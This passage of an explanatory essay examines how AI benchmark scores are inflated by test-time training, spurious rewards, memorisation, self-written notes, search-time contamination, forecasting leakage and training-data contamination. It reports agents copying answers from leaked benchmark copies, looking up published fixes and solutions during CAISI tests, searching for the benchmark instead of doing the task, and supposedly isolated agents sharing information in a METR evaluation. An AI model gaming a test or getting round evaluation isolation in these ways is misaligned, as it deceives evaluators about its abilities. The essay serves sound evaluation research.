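Zuo and colleagues offer a further explanation for why the training helps on hard tests. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the winning answer and correctly received a reward of 0. This argument is weaker than it looks, because when the winning answer is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward, and giving 0 to another wrong answer doesn't show the model which answer is right. Scattered errors may explain why the training did little harm on those questions, but they hardly explain why it helped.

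If TTRL only made the model settle on the answers that won its first majority vote, its final score could not exceed that vote's score. But on one set of contest problems, a smaller Qwen model beat its first vote by more than 20 percentage points. Training on one test also raised scores on others, so the model had learned something more general than which answer was most popular.

Some of what the smaller model learned may have been how to finish an answer. Before training, it got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 22.3% of the hardest, a surprisingly small gap if difficulty was what held it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the program cut answers off at 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% of them were right. On the hardest problems, the score rose only to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a lack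 of prior knowledge. The large gain on easy problems looks more like elicitation, meaning that training got the model to write shorter answers to problems it could already solve.

TTRL gives the model test questions without answers, but the questions are still test-supplied information. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, object that TTRL goes over the test questions repeatedly before the final scoring, whereas a deployed model has to answer each request as it comes in. The model scored 12.9% with the weights it had when the test began, and 40.2% after practising on the test questions without an answer key.

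### Random and wrong rewards

To find out what the votes contribute, one can replace them with something worse. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of problems with increasingly bad rewards, then tested it on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
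| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, which carries no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding the majority answer gained less than 6 points more than the coin toss. By contrast, Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse under the faulty rewards. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for a Llama model.

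Shao and colleagues trace part of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing short Python programs as part of its reasoning, although it can't run them. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, they attribute this increase to the training method's cap on how far one update can change an answer's probability. With random rewards, the effects of the cap don't cancel out, and on balance they favour whatever the model was already likely to do.

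But the habit of writing code cannot account for the whole gain. If the model's success rates with and without code stayed the same, writing code in every answer would raise its score from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

Some of the remaining gain may come from the model having memorized the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily raised Qwen's score, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly lowered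 it. They conclude that the main reason for the gains was contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions.

They also found a more mundane cause for much of the apparent gain. Qwen's standard conversation format lowered its score before training, and much of the gain only brought the score back to what the untrained model achieved without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several such results. Training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which doesn't change the model's weights.

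Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got such gains on artificial problems, using copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. In one experiment, they gave random rewards and used strings of random tokens as the training questions, under an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The model's score on a separate set of proper problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so the improvement must have come from abilities that the instruction brought out.

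The best run overstates the typical gain, though, and picking it requires the correct answers. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Random rewards therefore seem to work erratically, which fits the unstable results Wu and colleagues got on fresh arithmetic problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as unresolved because the competing studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings.

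The random reward is most useful as a control when interpreting a test score. A model rewarded by coin toss cannot learn from the rewards which answers are right. If it improves almost as much with coin tosses as with majority voting, most of the improvement is probably elicitation. Even then, the original score was not a good measure of what the model could do after a little more training. Mao and colleagues describe two copies of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on artificial arithmetic. With the same training on correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other.

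### Notes that later questions can use

Spurious feedback can improve a model's results even when its weights never change. *TR-ICRL* (2026) put rewards into the prompt as messages, and a Qwen model that got spurious messages still beat the plain model. The paper suggests this is partly because the model usually gets hard questions wrong, so a message saying "incorrect" on those questions tends to be true and prompts another try.

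Such messages can disappear after each question, but notes stay. *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, a system by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), gives a model a page of notes with each question. After answering, the model gets a second prompt asking it to revise the notes. It can add a method that seemed to work, correct an entry or delete one. It never learns whether its answer was right, so it has to judge this for itself. The next question comes with the revised page.

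The notes made a spectacular difference on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Early in the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. It saved the program in its notes and reused it for the rest of the test. Suzgun and colleagues also ran the system with the same instructions but permanently empty notes, which shows how much of each change depended on the notes:

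| Model and test | Plain prompt | Full instructions, empty notes | Full instructions, growing notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, engineering questions | 53.2% | 51.6% | 44.0% |

Another version of the system, which also looks up similar earlier questions, took GPT-4o to 99% on the Game of 24. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic by hand. On AIME 2024, half of Claude's gain came from better instructions, and the other half, four questions out of 30, came from the notes. On the engineering questions, GPT-4o did worse with notes than without.

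The Game of 24 suits this method because a single program solves every question. Other tests require strategies that are harder to write down. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with eight people, mainly on word games. In one of them, Twenty Questions, the player identifies a word by asking yes-or-no questions. After five practice rounds, each model wrote itself a strategy, which raised its Twenty Questions score by 4% to 6% of its starting value. In a second game, where the aim is to find the player with a different secret word, the models' win rates rose by at most about 3 percentage points, or one game in 32. None of the models improved on AIME 2025. The people learned faster and more steadily than the models.

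Eight people are a small sample, and the models are now old. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a strategy written by a person, which probably produced the most informative result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's win rate in the second game was 12.5% with no strategy, 15.6% with its own and 34.4% with the human one, so it was much better at following a good strategy than at writing one.

Bad notes can do harm. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system built to play the games of ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles. The player isn't told the rules and has to discover what each button does. The first version of the system used one model call to keep lists of guesses and confirmed observations and another to choose moves, and it solved two levels. The second version worked through a syllabus that began with what each action does and ended with how to win. A separate model call graded its understanding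 of each topic out of ten. When the grade reached eight, the system treated its notes on that topic as "facts" while studying the next one.

The second version finished its syllabus in about 32 actions and solved no levels. It had misread what changed on the screen from one move to the next, and later notes built on the error. The grader still scored the notes highly because they were consistent with one another. Arjmandi describes the 32 actions as a 50- to 94-fold gain in efficiency over systems that need 1,600 to 3,000, but that comparison is hard to accept when the system had learned the game wrongly. The high scores also show why a tester shouldn't use a system's own assessment of its notes as evidence that it has learned anything.

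### When one answer affects the next

Notes make a score depend on the length of the test. Suppose a system solves one kind of puzzle 10% of the time, and that the first success gives it a method that solves all the others. It gets question *i* right if it has found the method by then, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^*i*. Averaging over all the questions gives the expected score:

| Questions in the test | Expected score |
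|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 91% |

Each row uses the same system and the same puzzles, so none of these figures is the definitive measure of the system's ability. Adding questions to make the score more precise also changes the score.

The order of the questions also affects the score. Suppose a test has one easy question, which a system solves 90% of the time, and one hard question, which it solves 10% of the time. If it solves the easy one first, its notes raise its chance on the hard one to 60%, but solving the hard one first doesn't help with the easy one. With the easy question first, its chance on the hard one is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%, and its expected score is 72.5%. With the hard question first, its expected score is 50%. Suzgun and colleagues suggest putting simple, typical problems early so that the notes fill up with sound methods. That is sensible advice for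 someone who wants the system to learn, but it would let a tester raise a score by rearranging the questions.

The theory of human testing has a name for the assumption that fails here. *Local independence* means that, for a test-taker of a given ability, the answer to one question doesn't change the chance of getting another right. If θ is the ability and *x₁* to *xₙ* are the results on *n* questions, then

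P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

The condition "given θ" matters because people who get one question right tend to be more able, and so tend to get others right too. Local independence requires only that nothing besides ability links the answers. Several questions about the same reading passage can violate it, since one misunderstanding may cause wrong answers to all of them.

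When the assumption fails, the usual margins of error are too small. In the ten-question test above, the system has a 35% chance of never finding the method and scoring zero. If the ten answers were independent and each had the same 41% chance of being right, it would score zero about once in 200 tests. One run of such a test provides little evidence, however many questions it contains, because most of the answers depend on a single lucky discovery. The tester has to repeat the whole test from the start several times.

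Human test-takers can learn during an exam too, and psychometricians have models that allow for it. The standard starting point is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here *b* is the difficulty of the question. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A *dynamic* Rasch model lets ability grow during the test. In a simple version, θ becomes θ + δ*r*, where *r* is the number of questions the person has already answered and δ is the growth from each one. Other versions count only correct answers. If all the questions are equally difficult and someone starts 2 units below that difficulty, they have a 12% chance of getting the first one right. If δ is 0.5, the chance rises to 50% after four questions and 88% after eight.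 The model gives separate estimates of what the person could do at the start and how fast they improved.

This works only if the order varies. If everybody answers the questions in the same order, scores could rise towards the end because people learned or because the later questions were easier, and you can't tell which by collecting more data in that order. Shuffling the questions for each person solves the problem.

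Shuffling the questions is even more useful for testing AI systems than for testing people, because a tester can restart a model from the same saved weights and empty notes as often as necessary, but can't make a person forget an exam. If each restart uses a new order, the average score at each position gives a learning curve, and the score at the first position shows what the system could do before it had learned from any other question. The simple dynamic model assumes steady growth, which is doubtful for a system like GPT-4o with its Game of 24 program, because that system improved in one jump. With enough restarts, the tester can plot the curve without assuming its shape.

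A tester who only wants to measure stored knowledge can avoid all this by clearing the notes and restoring the weights before every question. That restores local independence, provided no other channel connects the questions, but there may be a channel the tester doesn't know about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared information with each other during an evaluation.

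### Systems with no separate training phase

Restoring the weights assumes that there is an original state to go back to. *Nested Learning* questions that assumption. It defines memory as any change in a network that an input causes, and learning as acquiring useful memories. By that definition, training and reading a prompt are the same kind of process at different speeds. *Nested Learning* describes the usual language model as a combination of two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token in the prompt, but what it picks up is lost when the prompt ends. The parts that hold long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. The model is like a person with a form of amnesia who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

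*Nested Learning* proposes filling the gap between the extremes with a design called Hope, in which different parts of the model update at different rates. Fast parts adapt and forget quickly, while slow parts change little and retain knowledge for longer. Such a system learns from test questions as it does from any other input, and a question may change some parts of the model but not others.

A tester can still work from a saved copy, but the copy has to be complete. *Nested Learning* notes that training programs keep running averages of recent updates, which hold information about how the model has been learning, and that developers normally discard these averages when training ends. If a copy of a continually learning system lacks them, it might answer the first question exactly as the original would, then learn differently from it.

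The harder problem is that a frozen copy may not represent the system customers use later. With an ordinary model, the weights a tester examines in March are the ones customers use in June. A system that learns from every conversation will have changed by then, possibly in the subject the test covered, and the developer would have to test it again to make any claim about the June version.

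## Looking up answers during the test

The web also changes between March and June, so a model that can search may answer the same question differently in each month, even if its weights stay fixed and it keeps no notes. A *search agent* is a language model connected to a search engine. It reasons in writing about what it needs to find and sends a query, and the search engine returns a list of web addresses with short extracts. The model chooses a page to open, and a program adds the page's text, or a summary of it, to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new material and either searches again or answers. It may send more than twenty queries for one question.

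Everything the agent looks up during the test is test-supplied information. Most of it is what the tester wants the agent to find, but some of it may come from the test itself. Researchers often publish benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, so that others can run them. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find a published copy with the answer next to it. *Search-time contamination* means retrieving pages derived from the test while taking it.

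### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues counted how often this happened to three agents from the AI search company Perplexity. They marked a question as affected if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. About 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which experts wrote in more than a hundred fields, were affected. The rate was 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

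The owners of HLE and GPQA had tried to prevent this. People had to request access to the questions, and the files contained a marker that helps AI developers keep them out of training data. But other users had posted open copies, some with the marker removed. In one log, a Perplexity agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, compared it with the answer in an open copy and submitted the copy's answer.

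These rates depend on the search tool as well as the model. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's previews. The count also leaves out copies on other sites.

On HLE, one Perplexity agent scored over 10 percentage points higher on affected questions than on the rest, and another about 20 points higher. That isn't good evidence of what the copies contributed, because the two groups contain different questions:

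score gap = effect of the copies + difference in difficulty

Comparing scores on affected and unaffected questions can hide the help an agent got from copies, as happened with GPQA. The agents did no better on the affected questions than on the others, and sometimes did worse. But when Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, the score of Perplexity's deep research agent fell, so the copies had been helping it. The affected questions were probably harder than average. If an agent would score 55% on them without a copy and 70% with one, and also scores 70% on the unaffected questions, the two groups' scores are equal even though the copies added 15 points.

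Blocking Hugging Face makes it possible to compare accuracy on the same questions with and without access to the site, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the result. Across the benchmarks, blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. The block also removes any legitimate material on Hugging Face, and the agent may find another copy of the answers elsewhere, so the result measures what that one site contributed.

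If the drop was 15 percentage points, it lowered the whole HLE score by only about half a point, because it affected just 3.4% of the questions. Han and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when rankings are close, and give the example of OpenAI's o3, which led o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE. Half a point wouldn't reverse that lead, though copies on other sites could make the effect larger.

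Each benchmark was also run without search, and separately with a date filter meant to exclude pages published after the benchmark. On HLE, search roughly tripled the deep research agent's score. The date filter removed part of that gain, but the agent still scored well above its result without search. That reduction is hard to interpret, because pages published after the release include copies of the test, discussions of it and ordinary new information. GPQA scores barely changed across conditions, which suggests that the models could use their weights alone to answer most of the questions they got right.

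### Three grades of leakage

An address that contains a benchmark's name doesn't show whether the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separated three grades of leakage:

| Grade | What the agent encounters | How the program detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that looks like a dataset or question bank | Patterns in the web address |
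| Question context | A page with the question's wording but no answer | The longest run of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with the question and its answer | A second language model reads the page |

On a sample that people had also labelled, the explicit-answer detector found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. The metadata detector is much cruder. Its patterns include the words "test" and "question", so it could flag an ordinary page about a blood test.

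Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. They conclude that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure matches the gap on HLE between the agent's score on all questions and its score on those with no suspicious search results. The same subtraction gives very different results on the other benchmarks:

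| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Score on all questions | Score with no suspicious results | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 87.34% | 90.24% | −2.90 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 94.86% | 94.24% | +0.62 |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 76.17% | 74.38% | +1.79 |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 91.28% | 92.78% | −1.50 |
| HLE, 149 questions | 2.0% | 24.83% | 20.78% | +4.05 |
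| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 40.61% | 37.64% | +2.97 |

The method assumes that the groups of questions are equally hard. If they were, inflation should be largest on MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. But the difference there is negative, so the questions that led to suspicious pages must have been harder than the rest.

Leaked answers alone can't explain the HLE figure. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and even if it would have got all three wrong without them, its score would have dropped by 2 points. The rest of the gap comes from 66 questions where the only warning sign was a suspicious address. The agent got 18 of these right, compared with 16 of the 77 questions that had no suspicious results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

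Leaked answers may have inflated the agent's MedMCQA score by more than 4 points. The agent got 95% of the questions with leaked answers right. The leaks added about 2.5 points to its total if it would otherwise have scored 84% on those questions, as it did on questions with only a suspicious address, and about 5.4 points if it would have scored 72%, as it did overall without search. To find out which estimate is closer, someone would have to rerun those questions with the leaking pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did.

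Wang and colleagues also used *survival analysis*, a method from medical research for studying how long it takes for something to happen. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and time is the number of turns through the search loop. The chance of the event at turn *t*, for an agent that hasn't yet been right, is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h₀(t) is the chance with no leakage, and each *x* changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered that grade of leakage. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which that grade multiplies the chance. For explicit answers, the ratio ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE, although the HLE estimate rests on three questions and could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 32. For suspicious addresses, it was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, more likely because lists of question banks turn up when an agent is already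 struggling than because they make it worse at medicine.

This analysis is better than comparing final scores because it compares agents that still have no correct answer at the same turn. It only partly removes the problem, though, because some of those questions are harder than others.

A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have added more than a couple of points. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches selected professional sources. But it found leaked answers to most of a sample of questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from a medical database that Valyu searches.

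### Tests that are newer than the model

Agents that write code or look for security flaws can also find solutions during a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search the logs of its past agent tests. Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that some agents had found published solutions to security puzzles online. Others had looked up newer versions of a program that already contained the bug fix they were supposed to write. Such successes were rare, making up at least 0.3% of the logs on the puzzles and 0.1% on the programming test.

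An agent can also find a solution without using the internet. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a puzzle in a configuration file in one of its own tests. A program's stored history can include the later fix too.

An agent can look up answers even when the test is newer than the model. A benchmark written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, but an agent that searches the web during the test may find copies of it. Many benchmarks also use past bugs and problems from past competitions, whose solutions people have since posted online.

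Looking something up is only a problem if it gives the agent help it wouldn't have in real work. An engineer with a new bug can read the manual but can't copy the fix, because nobody has written it yet. CAISI uses this comparison with real work to define what it calls solution contamination. Copying fixes makes a score overestimate how well the agent handles new bugs, but reading the manual doesn't.

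An agent's final answer often doesn't show how the agent got it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used language models to inspect the logs from four of those benchmarks. They found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which the scores alone would not have shown.

### Recall that passes for research

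The opposite error is to attribute an answer to an agent's search when the model already knew it. Developers measure search ability with OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts chosen to be hard to find on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave such questions to six recent models without any tools. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the weakest model answered 20.4%.

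In the same work, models then searched a fixed set of documents from which every page supporting the answer had been removed. Average success fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. In logs from normal searches, more than half of the queries used ideas that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had read. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess from memory and search for confirmation.

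The query logs support that conclusion better than the drop in scores does. Scores may have dropped because the agent abandoned guesses it found no support for, as a careful researcher should, or because it was misled by the remaining documents, which included pages chosen for their misleading similarity to the right ones.

To reduce the role of memory, the project wrote 335 new questions. Each depended on at least one obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, and reviewers discarded a question if they could find the same information in older pages. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, scores were much lower than on BrowseComp:

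| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* summarises the drop as roughly 25–40 points, but across all eleven models it ranged from 14 to 36. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five of the other models on the new questions.

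The drop measures the contribution of memory only if the new questions are no harder to research. People solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% of a sample from LiveBrowseComp, which is good evidence that the two are equally hard for people. But Kimi-K2.5's score fell by 30 points, even though it could answer only about 20% of BrowseComp questions without search. Memory could explain this if half-remembered facts help a model choose what to search for, but the new questions might also be harder for agents in some way that doesn't affect people.

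LiveBrowseComp's protection against models answering from memory weakens as developers train new models on later data. The test is also on Hugging Face, so an agent could find its questions while searching.

### Testing forecasters on the past

Forecasting is especially hard to test because the outcome must stay hidden. The most reliable test is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take years. Researchers therefore use *backtests*, in which a model predicts events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can get in.

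The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester uses the question in 2025 because the outcome is known. A yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the test date can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. A tester can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

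Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to keep out later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, the filter let through at least one page containing important later information, and for 41%, it let through a page that gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, with 81% and 55%.

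A page can keep its original date after someone updates it, or show the wrong date. An old article can appear beside a list of new headlines. Sometimes a page reveals the answer by omission. One question was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that included no war.

Forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events using different sets of pages. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that had important leaks, so almost all the apparent benefit of search came from the leaks. A typical backtest would show less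 inflation, because these were all questions for which the search had found the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the many clean ones around them.

Even a partial leak has a large effect on this score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size, and its square to (1 − *w*)². The share of the penalty that disappears is

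1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model without any hint would have given a 40% chance to something that happened. Its penalty would be 0.36. A hint that moves it halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the penalty by three quarters, to 0.09.

Better filters reduce leakage without eliminating it. *OracleProto* (2026) filtered search results by both date and content, but an audit of 10,000 remaining results found facts from after the cutoff date in 1.37% of them. If leaks are independent, a forecaster that reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one, though the leaked fact may be irrelevant to the question.

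Even if a search returns only pages from before a cutoff date, their ranking can reflect what people learned later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

The model's weights can leak outcomes too, because the stated end date of its training data is only approximate. Testers often check for this by comparing scores on events before and after that date. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't distinguish remembered outcomes from the better background knowledge a model legitimately has about the period near the end of its training. They tested five leading models on events from after the models' training data ended. Four did significantly better on the earlier events, which the usual check would treat as a sign of leakage.

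Outside information can solve this problem, though more questions won't. If the tester knows exactly when the training data ends, a sudden rise in errors at that date is evidence of leakage, because background knowledge should fade gradually. The tester can also compare the model with a second one that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose background knowledge fades in the same way. Any extra advantage the first model has on the earlier events is then an estimate of leakage.

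### What each remedy leaves measurable

Turning off search prevents all these leaks from the web, but it also makes it impossible to measure search. Other remedies keep some of that ability measurable:

| Remedy | What the tester can still measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed document collection | How well different models or search tools find and use the same pages | Performance on the live web |
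| Blocked sites | Performance on the rest of the live web | Copies on sites that nobody blocked |
| Date filter | Roughly, research with older information | Updated pages, wrong dates and modern rankings |
| Private questions | Performance on the full live web | Whether the questions are sound, since outsiders can't check them |
| Published logs | How the agent reached each answer | Leaks that reviewers fail to notice |

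A fixed collection allows the cleanest comparisons. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, assembled 100,195 documents for 830 BrowseComp questions, including both the pages needed to answer them and many distracting ones. They tested each model without documents, with a simple keyword search and with a stronger search tool:

| Model | No documents | Keyword search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
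| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

These results let us calculate *a*, the share of the answers a model lacked that it picks up during the test. For GPT-5, *a* is 0.40 with the keyword search and 0.60 with the stronger tool, so much of the agent's apparent skill depends on its search engine. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions, so its main difficulty was finding the pages rather than understanding them.

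The collection's questions and documents are fixed, so later models could learn the answers in training. Chen and colleagues suspect this had already happened with GPT-5 and o3, which is why the scores without documents are useful. The collection also leaves out interactive pages and video, which agents encounter on the real web.

Blocking internet access too strictly makes an agent look worse than it would be in real use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents most often used the internet to install software, which is a normal part of the work. CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline, but to let agents in its security tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

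Publishing the logs of an agent's searches puts the test questions, and often the answers, on the web, where later agents can find them. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative part of a test and keeping the rest private. Outsiders can then check how the agent reached its answers on the published part, and the other questions stay off the web for the next test.

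## Test questions already seen in training

Test questions that reach the web can end up in the training data of later models. This *training contamination* is the reverse of the problem with worked examples and search results, because the model did know the answer before the test. But it may have known it only from having seen the question, not through the ability the test was meant to measure. A closed-book test doesn't prevent this, because memorised answers are already in the weights when the test begins, so they count as stored knowledge and raise *k* like any others. These answers are evidence of what the model knew, but it is a mistake to infer from them that it can solve similar problems.

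SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that, for some tasks, every leading model tested could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. Models that had seen the problems were also more likely to succeed, because some of the automatic tests depend on information that the task description leaves out. OpenAI audited just over a quarter of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct fixes. A model can pass such a task by remembering the original fix, even if a competent programmer would fail it.

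### Copies, paraphrases and related questions

Contamination doesn't require an exact copy. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, defined it as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test question, and sorted the leaks by what had happened to the test on its way into the training data:

| Type | What the training data contains |
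|---|---|
| Verbatim | The test as published |
| Distributed | Test items scattered among other documents |
| Masked | Items with a part missing, such as answers without the passages they refer to |
| Noised | Paraphrases, or a different correct answer to the same question |
| Augmented | Items with something added, such as an open question turned into multiple choice |

One definition of contamination excludes general knowledge of the language, practice on the same kind of task, and test questions without their answers. By this definition, the test-time reinforcement learning of Zuo and colleagues involves no contamination, because it trains the model on test questions without giving it the answers.

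Palavalli and colleagues further trained GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on altered copies of several tests. For each contaminated model, they trained a counterpart on other items from the same dataset. The counterparts often did just as well, which means that much of the benefit came from training on that kind of item rather than from seeing the test questions.

GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but a recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters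 mainly detect shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The data also contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in another test, ZebraLogic, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not trained on in any form. Training on exact copies raised accuracy only slightly more. The model's score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain was narrow. However, random guessing would score about 24% on those puzzles, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement.

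In a second experiment, they mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data, with four duplicates per test problem in every 10,000 examples. Scores on the other half of MuSR were 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. The researchers call this dose realistic, but the rate comes from MBPP, and their search found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems.

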